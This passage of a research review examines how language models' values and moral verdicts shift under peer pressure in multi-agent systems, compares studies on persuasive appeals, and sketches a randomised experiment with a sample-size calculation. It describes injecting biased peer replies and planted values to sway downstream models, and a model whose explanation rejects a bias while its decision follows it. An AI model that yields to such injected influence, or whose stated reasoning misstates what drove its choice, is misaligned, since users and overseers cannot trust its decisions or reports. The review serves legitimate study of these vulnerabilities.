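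### How a shift spreads through a network

In a larger system, a model may receive messages from peers that have been influenced by others. Liu and colleagues define system susceptibility as the average change in the final models' scores, divided by the change the researchers tried to cause at the source. Suppose a model normally scores 3 on detachment and a prompt pushes it towards 10, an intended change of 7 points. If the final models' scores change by 1.4 points on average, system susceptibility is 1.4 / 7 = 0.2.

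They first arranged the models in layers of five, with each model reading every answer from the previous layer. After they put pressure on the first layer, the shift persisted for a value with β = 0.98, faded more quickly for one with β = 0.59, and soon disappeared for one with β = 0.28. This is because, in the straight-line equation, each layer passes on a fraction β of the shift it receives. After four steps, 92% of the shift would remain for the first value (0.98⁴), 12% for the second (0.59⁴) and less than 1% for the third (0.28⁴).

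Liu and colleagues then applied pressure to one model at a time in networks of different shapes. The shift was larger when the affected model was at the centre and when its message could reach more of the final models, directly or through others. The shift was smaller when the affected model also read messages from many unaffected peers, which diluted the pressure. The networks ranged from 4 to 11 models, so they compare positions within each network and don't rank the shapes.

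An average can hide a large shift in a single model. In another 60 tests, average system susceptibility was 0.10, but the most affected final model shifted twice as much, and by more than 0.3 in 15 of the tests.

A simple formula based on β, the share of final models within reach, and the number of incoming messages explained only 12% of the variation in system susceptibility. In star-shaped networks, where all messages pass through one central model, its predictions ran slightly in the wrong direction. Position matters, but the network diagram and β values aren't enough to predict how far a shift will spread.

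An experiment on decisions supports the view that a model's position in a network matters. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model predict facts about people, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000. They replaced some of the models' replies with a sexist one that answered yes for every man and no for every woman. In a star network of Qwen3-8B models, replacing the central model's reply changed about 27% of the outer models' decisions. Replacing the replies of one to three outer models had almost no effect on the central model's final decision. In networks where most models read each other's replies, decisions changed little unless four of the five replies were biased.

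Other studies disagree about how much the network matters in large populations. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents trying to agree on one of two words, using response patterns taken from four language models. Some agents never changed their word. In the network where connections were most unevenly distributed, these agents could overturn an established choice when they made up 3% of the population and held the best-connected positions. They had to make up 16% when placed at random and 35% when they held the least connected positions.

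*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) found almost the opposite with eight small models that discussed factual claims. In groups of 12 models, changing how the models were connected moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

The tasks may explain much of the difference. Agents that choose a shared word gain by matching their neighbours, whereas a model that judges a factual claim already leans toward an answer. In ValueFlow's equation, that leaning is part of c. If β is below 1 and a group keeps exchanging answers, its score approaches c / (1 − β), wherever it started. The model's own tendency therefore determines where a long discussion ends, although the network can determine how far a single push spreads. With c = 3 and β = 0.59, for example, a group pushed down to 2 climbs back to 6.7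 after four rounds and eventually settles near 7.3.

### A value passed down a writing pipeline

Liu and colleagues also tested a more practical task, in which three copies of Qwen3-8B wrote an opinion piece together. A planner wrote an outline, a drafter turned it into about 250 words, and a reviser polished the draft. In half of the 36 runs, Liu and colleagues instructed the planner to hold a particular value strongly, either detachment or national security. The drafter and reviser received no such instruction. GPT-5-mini then rated how strongly each text endorsed the value, from 1 to 7.

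| Value | Planner's instructions | Outline | Draft | Final piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detachment | No value added | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Detachment | Value added | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.89 |
| National security | No value added | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| National security | Value added | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

An ordinary outline on what makes a meaningful career mentioned personal values, contributing to society and growth. The outline with detachment added praised freedom from "materialistic concerns", and the final piece kept that theme.

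The value reached readers almost undiminished, which matters to anyone who relies on such a pipeline. The result is weaker evidence about susceptibility, because the drafter's job was to write from the outline and the reviser had instructions not to add new claims, so both could preserve the value just by following instructions. Liu and colleagues also chose two values with high β. Running the same test with true friendship or equality would show whether β matters when a model is carrying out someone else's plan.

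### How well the ranking of values holds up

The program that optimised the peers' prompts used the same questions that later measured the receiver's shift, which could have made some values look more susceptible than they are. To check this, Liu and colleagues wrote five new questions for each value and estimated β again. The rank correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.60, where 1 would mean an identical order. The order was broadly similar, but many individual values must have changed rank.

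Some of the questions were also ambiguous. Human raters agreed with the intended meaning of "yes" in about 87% of a sample of 168. One published example appears to have its scoring reversed, since it treats "yes" to "Do you feel the need to control others?" as a rejection of social power. Because the same scoring applies to the peers and the receiver, a reversed question reduces the range of both scores but leaves the slope between them roughly intact.

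The judge's reliability is a smaller concern. Its ratings of 224 answers correlated at 0.83 with those of two human raters and differed from their average by 0.79 points, and peer pressure usually moved scores much further than that. Liu and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.86 between two judge models, but they give the same figure for agreement on individual answers and on the ranking of values, so it's unclear how stable the ranking is.

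A straight line fits most values reasonably well. For the median value, the peers' average score explained about 75% of the variation in Qwen3-8B's scores and 73% in GPT-4o's. The fit was poor mainly where the model barely responded to its peers. For GPT-4o's endorsement of honesty, for example, the peers' scores explained only 5% of the variation.

Even so, a single slope may hide differences between weak and strong pressure. When Liu and colleagues estimated β separately for the two, the rankings correlated at only 0.55. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) reports an S-shaped response in Gemini 1.5 Flash, which rarely changed a yes-or-no answer until the share of disagreeing peers reached a threshold, then changed it nearly every time. If endorsement of a value follows such a curve, β averages over a range where peers have almost no effect and one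 where they are decisive.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the receiver was just responding to confident language. For ten values, they prompted peers to express strong opinions without promoting any value. The receiver's scores then varied by 1.94 points on average, compared with 6.12 points when the peers promoted or rejected the value. They attribute the difference, 68% of the 6.12 points, to the values expressed in the messages.

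Part of that difference may come from the peers' answers alone. A peer that rejects equality answers "no" when asked whether everyone should have the same opportunities, and the receiver could copy the "no" without being influenced by what the peer wrote about equality. A condition that showed the receiver only the peers' answers would help separate copying from persuasion, but *ValueFlow* doesn't include one.

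The choice of models also limits the ranking. All five are old by the standards of late 2026, and the group averages come from Qwen3-8B alone. Chataigner and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B alongside newer models and found it the most inclined to adopt the injected bias. The similarly sized Qwen3.5-9B generally showed smaller effects, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B moved away from the bias when the models answered in a chain. Newer models may therefore shift by a different amount or in the opposite direction.

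Evidence from other methods offers only loose support. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 models in *Do LLMs Have Values?* and report that a prompt can shift some values, while others need further training. This agrees with the general claim that some values shift more easily than others, but a developer's prompt is not the same as pressure from peers.

Ordinary conversation also seems to move values much less than five extreme peers do. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave 1,200 simulated people value profiles from a worldwide survey and had them discuss topics such as the retirement age in about 4,000 conversations. Only 2% to 7% drifted substantially from the values they expressed at the start. But more than half had failed to express their assigned profile, so the low figure measures how stable their expressed values were, whether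 or not those values matched the profile.

### Endorsement and verdicts

A model's endorsement of a value and its verdict can change independently, so a value with low susceptibility may still be persuasive. For example, an appeal to true friendship could change Model B's verdict by showing that friendship favours the other side.

β is also hard to relate to persuasion because of the direction of the pressure. For values that Qwen3-8B already endorsed, *ValueFlow* measured how far peers could weaken its support, whereas someone making a value appeal usually wants the receiver to give a value more weight. The two effects can differ considerably. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert asked Gemini whether it valued something, such as the moral principles behind green energy, it switched from "yes" to "no" half the time when about 85% of its peers disagreed, but from "no" to "yes" half the time when only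 63% did. This asymmetry may partly explain the low average for self-transcendence, if Qwen3-8B endorsed most of those values from the start. It can't fully explain it, because the model presumably endorsed curiosity too, and that shifted a lot.

A dispute also forces values to compete, whereas each ValueFlow question covers only one value. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers to a questionnaire with their responses to concrete dilemmas. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. In the dilemmas, benevolence and tradition gained priority for all ten models, while universalism lost priority for eight and conformity for nine. If a model's priorities change this much between a questionnaire and a dilemma, a ranking of values by how easily its questionnaire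 answers shift is weak evidence about which appeal would change its verdict.

A model's decision can shift toward a peer's bias even when its explanation rejects that bias. Chataigner and colleagues read the explanations behind Qwen3-8B's changed income predictions and found that the model sometimes explicitly rejected reasoning based on gender but still reversed its decision in the biased direction. It treated a woman's education or investment income as insufficient, though it had earlier accepted the same evidence. A test that measured only the model's endorsement of equality could easily have missed this change.

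## Do particular moral appeals or outlooks win more debates?

Most of the debaters described so far had no assigned character, but in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu and colleagues gave each debater a political outlook and a personality. Some of these characters did better than others, though the study can't show that their moral appeals were the reason. A few experiments assign the moral appeal itself, but they don't yet give a reliable ranking of values.

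### Debates between characters

Each persona had an age, gender, country, social class, political outlook and personality. The political outlooks combined left or right on economics with libertarian or authoritarian on social questions. For personality, the researchers set one of five standard traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism) to high or low and left the others neutral. They drew 500 personas at random from about 10,000 combinations and ran the study on GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B.

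A model, playing different characters, first rated each of the 131 relationship disputes from 1 (the narrator is at fault) to 5 (the others are). For each dispute, the researchers then picked ten pairs of characters who had disagreed. The characters in each pair took turns arguing for up to five rounds and rated the dispute again after every turn. The researchers told them that they could keep or change their rating, and that honesty mattered more than consistency. The debate ended early if the ratings converged.

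Liu and colleagues used three measures of success:

- The consensus rate is the share of debates that end with both characters giving the same answer.
- The self-alignment rate, which they also call the win rate, is the share of debates in which a character's final answer matches its first one.
- Efficiency is the average number of turns needed to reach consensus, so a lower number is better.

None of these alone measures persuasion. Suppose three characters each take part in ten debates, and both sides keep their first answers whenever they don't agree.

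| Character | Opponent adopts its answer | It adopts the opponent's answer | No agreement | Consensus rate | Self-alignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
| Yielding | 0 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 20% |
| Stubborn | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 100% |

The persuasive and yielding characters have the same consensus rate, although one always convinces its opponent and the other always gives in. The stubborn character has a perfect "win rate" because it always keeps its own answer, but it convinces no one. The two rates are more informative together. If a character reaches consensus in 80% of debates and keeps its own answer in 60%, it must do both in at least 40%, and in those debates its opponent adopted its answer.

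Characters with a libertarian outlook did better than authoritarian ones, whose debates also ran longer. Liu and colleagues single out the libertarian left, which had high consensus and self-alignment rates and reached agreement in fewer turns. Characters with low agreeableness did poorly on both rates, and those with high openness or conscientiousness did well. The researchers also note that personalities with higher consensus rates tended to be more easily persuaded, so some of their apparent success came from giving in.

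The prompts that defined the characters partly determined how readily they yielded. The prompt for high agreeableness describes someone "always willing to put others before yourself", and the prompt for low agreeableness describes someone selfish, arrogant and competitive. A model that follows the first description will concede more often than one that follows the second, whatever its opponent argues.

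The model's own leanings may also have helped some characters. GPT-4o blamed the narrator less when it had no character to play than in any character group. Among the political groups, the libertarian left blamed the narrator least, so its verdicts were closest to those GPT-4o gave without a character. If GPT-4o gradually slips out of character during a debate, its answers will drift towards those verdicts, and the libertarian left will seem to have persuaded it. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Llama 4 Maverick leaned the other way when it had no character, yet Liu and colleagues found broadly similar results for it.

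Speaking order made no significant difference here to how often GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick reached consensus, though it had large effects in some of the debates described earlier.

### Emotion, credibility and logic

Liu and colleagues also had a model rate every turn for Aristotle's three kinds of appeal: pathos (emotion), ethos (the speaker's credibility or authority) and logos (logic). The table shows the average ratings for the first and last turns.

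| Political outlook | Emotion | Credibility | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 3.22 → 3.03 | 2.58 → 2.38 | 3.32 → 3.23 |
| Libertarian right | 2.81 → 2.55 | 2.52 → 2.30 | 3.52 → 3.41 |
| Authoritarian left | 3.13 → 2.87 | 2.61 → 2.50 | 3.34 → 3.26 |
| Authoritarian right | 2.84 → 2.56 | 2.64 → 2.57 | 3.42 → 3.41 |

Emotional appeals do not seem to explain which groups won more debates. The libertarian left was both the most successful group and the most emotional, but the authoritarian left was almost as emotional and did poorly. Groups differed in emotion mainly by whether they were left or right, and in success mainly by whether they were libertarian or authoritarian.

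The personality results don't link success to one kind of appeal either. Characters high in neuroticism made the most emotional appeals (3.49 in the first turn), and Liu and colleagues associate neuroticism with less persuasive success. Openness and conscientiousness were both associated with success, but open characters appealed more to emotion (3.14 against 2.78) and conscientious ones more to credibility (2.94 against 2.73).

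All three kinds of appeal became weaker during the debates. Among the political groups, emotion fell by 0.19 to 0.28 points and logic by at most 0.11. Liu and colleagues conclude that the arguments became more tempered. The appeals may also have weakened because many debates end when one side gives in. A character that agreed with its opponent was instructed to explain why, and it had less need to persuade when doing so.

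Over the same turns, the models became more certain of their ratings. The typical probability of the chosen rating rose from about 76% to 99%, whether or not the character had changed its rating. Other experiments found that stating an answer can raise a model's confidence in it, so the increase doesn't show that better arguments were winning.

The main limitation is that the researchers assigned the characters but only observed which moral appeals they made. An authoritarian character might tell the narrator who turned away his brother that he failed in his duty to his family. It might also blame narrators more often, write in a harsher tone and refuse to compromise. If such characters lose more debates, any of these differences could be the cause.

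The same limitation applies to appeals written by people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people explain an opinion and mark the replies that change it. The study paired each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight models then played the original poster and judged whether each reply would change their view.

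Replies that combined emotion, credibility and logic changed the poster's view in 57% of cases, and the models predicted a change in 66% on average. No other combination did better with either people or models. The 57% compares with a success rate of 50% across all replies, which was set by the study's design. The models' 66% can't be compared with that 50%, because their overall rates differed widely, at about 33% for GLM-4.7 and 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Length may explain some of the combination's success, since longer replies were more persuasive and have more room for several kinds of appeal. The models gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to credibility. An appeal that persuades people may therefore be less effective on models, though the models were playing someone else, not defending their own verdicts.

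### Experiments that assign the appeal

Researchers have to control which appeal each model reads to isolate that appeal's effect. Early work on moral persuasion between models didn't do this. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), one model tried to change another's choice in an ambiguous situation and was free to use any argument. The paper used utilitarian, duty-based and virtue-based instructions only in a separate test, where they changed a model's answers to a questionnaire.

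In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) assigned the style of argument. A model read opinions from five peers. One to three of them argued for a wrong answer by stressing their expertise, presenting structured logic or using vivid emotional language. Appeals to credibility or logic could make the model more likely to accept the wrong answer, depending on the model and the task. Because the questions had correct answers, a claim of expertise was relevant evidence, which it might not be in a family dispute.

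Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to moral debate in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. One model tried for ten rounds to change another's position on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 questions about whether to comply with a risky request. They assigned the persuader one of five techniques: giving information, appealing to values, describing social norms, encouraging empathy or citing high-status supporters. They ran each question three times. The table shows how often the receiver's stated position changed.

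| Receiver | Information | Values | Norms | Empathy | High-status supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 60.8% | 62.9% | 65.7% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.2% | 22.8% | 22.4% | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 22.8% | 23.9% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 37.8% | 41.7% | 41.1% | 38.3% | 42.2% |

The choice of receiver made far more difference than the choice of technique. No technique was best for all four models, and citing high-status supporters worked best on DeepSeek but worst on Claude. Many of the gaps between techniques are small enough to be due to chance. With 180 trials per technique, two figures near 65% would typically differ by about 5 points even if the techniques were equally effective.

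The ranking also depends on how persuasion is measured. Appealing to values changed GPT-5's stated position least often, but it produced the largest average shift on a 100-point agreement scale (35.6 points, compared with 27.0 for empathy). Geng and colleagues also tested whether the models acted differently afterwards and found no significant effect of technique.

This experiment can show whether appealing to values works better than giving information, but not whether appeals to autonomy work better than appeals to honesty, because the persuader chose which values to invoke. The persuader also wrote its own messages, so those using different techniques may have differed in length and quality as well as in the type of appeal.

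### A ranking of nine named values

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a ranking from assigned values. It uses 358 everyday dilemmas with two options, and each option is labelled with the value it mainly serves. In one, an injured footballer must decide whether to play in a decisive match, and playing serves courage. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered the dilemmas with no added text, with a short cue favouring one option's value, and with the same cue reversed to favour the other's.

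The researchers tested seven kinds of cue. In one, the user states a personal preference for the option that prioritises courage. In others, the model is told that a survey supports that value or that a helpful assistant would. On average, a cue changed how often a model chose an option by 12.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points when the researchers repeated the question without a cue.

The second column below shows how much a cue multiplied the odds of the option it favoured, calculated from the published average changes in log-odds. The third column covers cases where the model first chose the other option. The last column covers cases where the model first chose the favoured option and the cue made it switch.

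| Value named in the cue | Odds multiplied by | Choices that changed towards the value | Choices that changed away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 2.4 | 35.8% | 2.6% |
| Loyalty | 2.1 | 28.9% | 1.8% |
| Sacrifice | 2.1 | 31.0% | 3.4% |
| Compassion | 2.0 | 32.4% | 3.5% |
| Courage | 1.8 | 26.2% | 3.3% |
| Self | 1.5 | 25.1% | 5.1% |
| Honesty | 1.5 | 23.1% | 3.8% |
| Responsibility | 1.3 | 19.2% | 5.3% |
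| Integrity | 1.3 | 15.5% | 4.4% |

Prompts that named patience were more than twice as effective at changing a model's choice as prompts that named integrity. This is better evidence about values than a count of inherited values, because the researchers chose which value each prompt named and compared the model's choice with the one it made in the same dilemma when no value was named.

Patience may still not be the more persuasive value, because each value appeared in a different set of dilemmas, and the choices in the patience dilemmas may have been closer. Some values also point more clearly to one option. Courage favours playing the match, but integrity could support either side of many disputes, and the options don't name the values. Integrity and responsibility had the smallest effects and were also among the three values that most often drove models away from the favoured option. We'd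 expect this if the models sometimes misread which option the cue supported.

The cues also name a value without arguing for it. For example, "I would prefer the option that prioritises loyalty" gives the model no reason to think loyalty matters in this case. Cues that stated the user's preference or happiness had the strongest effects in these dilemmas, so the experiment partly measured willingness to please a user, and a peer in a debate doesn't have a user's standing with the model.

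In the everyday dilemmas, where the cues named a value, only 0.2% of the significant effects went in the opposite direction to the cue, compared with 17.7% in a test where the models chose whose lives to save and the cues named a group of people. The reversals in that test often happened because the model was trying to avoid discrimination.

### Moral theories as arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small Gemma 4 model argue 156 dilemmas from classic novels, each from five moral perspectives: Kantian duty, utilitarianism, virtue, care and the social contract. The model wrote eight arguments for each dilemma and perspective, then judged them in pairs. It compared only arguments from the same perspective, so the results don't show whether a utilitarian argument beats one based on care. The model also rated the quality of the arguments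 and had no verdict of its own that they could change.

In the experiment, the judge favoured words such as "must" and "should" more than any other feature the researchers measured, and training the model on these judgments made it use such words more often under all five theories. An argument from duty naturally contains many of these words, so it could beat an argument from care because it sounds more decisive, even if the receiver doesn't find duty itself more persuasive.

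Group discussion may favour utilitarian arguments. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models that discussed moral dilemmas in groups gave more utilitarian judgments than models working alone, including on whether to kill one person to save many. But this shift doesn't show which arguments caused it. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested models programmed with either utilitarian or duty-based principles, but their task was to persuade people rather than other models.

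### Do appeals work best when they match the receiver's values?

The results may be mixed because no appeal works best on every model. Geng and colleagues cite research in which moral arguments persuaded people more when the speaker framed them in terms of the listener's own values. If the same holds for models, an appeal to personal boundaries should work best on a model whose answers already give weight to personal boundaries.

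Testing the matching hypothesis requires at least two appeals and two kinds of receiver. In the brother's case, an argument that no one is at fault could appeal to personal boundaries, or to family bonds, since brothers may get on better if they live apart. Suppose the boundaries argument persuades 40% of receivers and the family argument 20%, whatever the receivers value. Boundaries are then the stronger appeal, but matching has no effect. The hypothesis predicts that the boundaries argument's advantage will be largest among receivers that value boundaries and will shrink or reverse among those that value family.

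No published experiment appears to have directly tested which moral appeals or outlooks best persuade language models. The values technique in Geng and colleagues' study comes closest, because it encouraged the persuader to link its position to the receiver's values. It had no consistent advantage over the other techniques. But the persuader may have guessed the receiver's values wrongly, and the study had no comparison condition in which the persuader appealed to values the receiver did not hold. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) assigned values to the targets of persuasion, such as liking safety and disliking fast development, but the targets were people or a simple program that always made the best choice for its assigned values.

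There is more evidence about what models value than about which moral appeals win debates. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) had 21 models rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, each designed to show a violation of one moral foundation or merely of a social norm. In a loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, the models on average judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The largest gap was on loyalty, and more capable models generally differed more from people. All 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may judge differently.

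Models also draw on fewer values than people when they explain their verdicts. Russo and colleagues found that the ten most common values made up 81.6% of models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. The two top-ten lists shared nine values, but models rarely went beyond these common values and neglected considerations such as inclusivity and child welfare.

If appeals work best when they match a model's values, these profiles suggest that appeals to care, fairness and autonomy should persuade models most, and appeals to loyalty, authority and sanctity least. But the opposite is also plausible, because a model that cites autonomy in most of its explanations has probably already considered it, so another appeal to autonomy would add little. An appeal to something the model overlooked, such as a child's welfare, could give it a new reason to change its verdict.

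The available evidence doesn't settle which is right. Chen and colleagues found that models were more persuaded by replies that shared more words with the original post, whereas people were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new content. This fits the idea that models respond to familiar considerations, but shared words are only a rough sign of shared values.

Blandfort and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, if anything. Loyalty, which Kirgis found models give less weight to than people do, was among the most effective values to name, and honesty was among the least. They also tested whether models were easier to push towards values they already preferred. Their main text reports the reverse, with a correlation of −0.36 between the strength of a preference and how much more easily cues pushed the model towards it than away from it, but a figure in their appendix gives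 0.07 for the same dilemmas, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither correlation supports matching, though a model that already chooses the favoured option nearly every time has little room to move further towards it.

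## What experiment would show which value moves a verdict?

The experiment would randomly assign the value that the peer's argument appeals to, and keep the dispute, the receiver and the peer's verdict the same. Without random assignment, as in an ordinary debate, the speaker probably chooses values that suit the dispute. Its appeals to personal boundaries might then change more verdicts than its appeals to family only because it used them in easier cases.

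*The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2021) has the closest existing design, though it tested people. It covered 12 British policy issues, such as a sugar tax and a third runway at Heathrow, and 14 kinds of appeal, including appeals to morality, fairness and expertise. Blumenau and Lauderdale prepared one argument of each kind for each side of each issue, 336 in all, adapting speeches from Parliament where they could. They then showed 3,317 people pairs of arguments and asked which was more persuasive. An experiment on language models could use the same structure and count changed verdicts directly.

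### One trial, step by step

In the case of the brother who asks to move in, the experiment would run as follows.

1. The researcher gives Model B the dispute ten times, with no peer, and records each verdict. Suppose it blames the narrator in eight runs and no one in two. The researcher saves one of the eight explanations and presents it as Model B's earlier answer in every later trial.
2. The researcher fixes the peer's verdict, here that no one is at fault. Every message about this dispute supports that verdict, so every value has to produce the same change.
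3. For each value that can reasonably support the verdict, the researcher prepares two or three short arguments.
4. Before any trial, the researcher checks that the arguments are equally long, add no facts to the post and receive similar ratings for strength. A labeller who doesn't know the intended value confirms that readers can recognise it.
5. A random draw selects one value and one of its arguments. In a new conversation, Model B reads the dispute, its earlier answer and the argument, and gives a verdict.
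6. The researcher records whether Model B adopted the peer's verdict, kept its own or moved to a third one, and then repeats the draw with other disputes and receivers.

The peer has no name or track record, and its message always appears in the same place, because source and order can change a verdict on their own.

Recording the verdict several times lets the researcher start from Model B's usual answer, which guards against regression to the mean. The runs should use the model's normal temperature. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under study. At a temperature of zero, a model that normally blames the narrator in 60% of runs might do so every time, which would hide how close the case was.

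Asking a model for a second verdict invites it to revise the first. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* (McDonald and Hanmer, 2023) reports evidence from two survey experiments that arguments appear to have larger effects when people state their opinion both before and after reading, because they have an opportunity to update it. In this design, the opportunity is the same for every value, so the comparison between values remains fair. The overall rate of change would still overstate the effect of the arguments, so some trials must contain no argument.

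### What the receiver reads

The trials fall into five conditions. The rates below are invented.

| Condition | What the peer's message contains | Model B adopts the peer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No peer | There is no message | 8% |
| Verdict alone | "No one is at fault" | 15% |
| Neutral text | The verdict and a summary of the dispute, as long as an argument | 17% |
| Value named | The verdict and the words "personal boundaries" or "family bonds" | 19% (boundaries), 18% (family) |
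| Value argued | The verdict and an argument from that value | 35% (boundaries), 30% (family) |

The first two conditions are the self-reflection control and the stance-only condition described earlier. The neutral text shows how much a longer message changes the verdict without appealing to any value.

In this example, naming a value adds only one or two percentage points over the neutral text. Arguing from it adds another 16 points for personal boundaries and 12 for family bonds. Personal boundaries therefore lead family bonds by 5 points when the peer argues from the value and by 1 point when the peer only names it. If the lead were 5 points in both conditions, the value's name would be enough to explain it. Blandfort and colleagues' cues named a value without arguing for it, as in the fourth condition, so their ranking of nine values might not hold in the fifth, where the peer argues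 from the value.

### Using each value on both sides

Appeals to personal boundaries usually support someone who has refused a request. If the models receiving arguments clear narrators more readily than they blame them, boundaries will seem persuasive because of the verdicts they accompany.

Suppose receivers adopt 50% of verdicts that clear the narrator and 10% of verdicts that blame the narrator, whatever the argument. If 80% of appeals to boundaries support clearing the narrator, those appeals succeed 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% of the time. If 20% of appeals to family support clearing the narrator, those appeals succeed 18% of the time. The 24-point gap comes entirely from how often each value is paired with a verdict that clears the narrator. If that share were half for both values, both would succeed 30% of the time.

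The researcher can achieve this balance by choosing disputes in which each value can be used both for and against the narrator. An appeal to boundaries supports a narrator who won't let a brother move in, but counts against one who turns up uninvited to stay with a sister. Family bonds can be a reason to take the brother in, or a reason to refuse, since brothers may get on better if they live apart. Using each value on both sides also shows whether it persuades in general or only when it excuses someone.

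Some values will not fit every dispute. Blumenau and Lauderdale considered appeals to freedom but dropped them because they found such arguments too difficult to write for all 12 issues. Autonomy, which Russo and colleagues found models mention most, could cause the same difficulty. The researcher could assign each value only to disputes it fits and compare two values only on the disputes they share. The results would then apply only to those disputes.

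### Making the arguments comparable

An argument from family bonds might mention that the brother has nowhere else to go. If the post doesn't say so, this new fact could change the verdict whichever value the argument appeals to. The arguments should therefore include only facts stated in the post.

Blumenau and Lauderdale measured seven other features of their arguments, including length, readability and emotional language. Only length had a clear effect, with people finding longer arguments somewhat more persuasive. The two least persuasive kinds of argument, personal attacks and metaphors, were also shorter than average. Adjusting for the measured features slightly narrowed the gap between these two kinds and the rest.

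The design needs more than one argument for each value, because a single text may be unusually good or bad. Wang and Koch had GPT-4o write the arguments for 20 of their dilemmas five times. Ratings of persuasiveness depended mainly on the dilemma and the position argued for. The intraclass correlation was 0.83, and it would be 1 if all five versions of each argument always received the same rating. Two or three versions may therefore be enough, leaving more of the budget for additional disputes.

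### The average effect of a value

The main result of the experiment is the average change in adoption when one value replaces another:

effect(v, w) = average of [p(d, r, v) − p(d, r, w)]

Here p(d, r, v) is the probability that receiver r adopts the peer's verdict in dispute d after reading an argument based on value v. The average runs over all disputes, receivers and versions of the argument. In the invented results above, for Model B in this dispute, the effect of replacing family bonds with personal boundaries is 35% − 30% = 5 percentage points.

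Political scientists estimate the same kind of quantity with conjoint experiments, in which people choose between descriptions, such as profiles of political candidates, whose attributes vary at random. The quantity, called the average marginal component effect, is the average change in the probability of choosing a description when one attribute changes and the others stay the same. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) credits Hainmueller and colleagues with introducing it in 2014. In the debate experiment, the message replaces the description, the value is the attribute of interest, and the other attributes include length, tone and the verdict.

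With 48 values, reporting every effect relative to one reference value would be awkward. The researcher could instead report each value's marginal mean, which *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes as the level of favourability towards everything with a given feature, ignoring all other features. Here it is the share of trials in which receivers adopted the peer's verdict after an argument from that value. The difference between two values' marginal means equals the average effect of replacing one with the other, if both appeared with the same mix of disputes and receivers.

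*MoCa* (2023) has already estimated average marginal component effects for language models' moral judgments. The attributes it studied came from stories used in earlier experiments, not from a peer's argument, and were not randomly assigned to the stories for this purpose. The paper acknowledges that the selection of stories may have biased its estimates.

An average can also hide opposite effects, as *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns. An average effect of 5 points could mean that boundaries have an advantage of 5 points with every receiver, or an advantage of 15 with half of them and a disadvantage of 5 with the rest. The analysis therefore needs a separate term for each combination of receiver and value:

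P(adopt) = a(d, s) + b(r) + τ(v) + λ(r, v) + γ · x(m)

- a(d, s) is the starting rate for dispute d when the peer supports verdict s. It absorbs the fact that some verdicts are easier to argue for.
- b(r) is how readily receiver r adopts a peer's verdict in general.
- τ(v) is the effect of value v compared with a reference value, such as family bonds.
- λ(r, v) is the extra effect of value v on receiver r. These terms have to average zero across receivers, or τ(v) will describe only one receiver.
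- γ · x(m) adjusts for measured features of the message, such as small remaining differences in length.

This version gives effects in percentage points. A logistic version would give them in log-odds.

Trials on the same dispute tend to have similar outcomes, so the analysis shouldn't count them as independent. Clustering the standard errors by dispute corrects for this, and the correction can be large. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the uncorrected one.

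### How many trials?

Suppose one value persuades in 30% of trials and another in 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about 1,370 independent trials for each value:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The expression in brackets is the chance variation in the two rates, and 0.05 is the difference between them.

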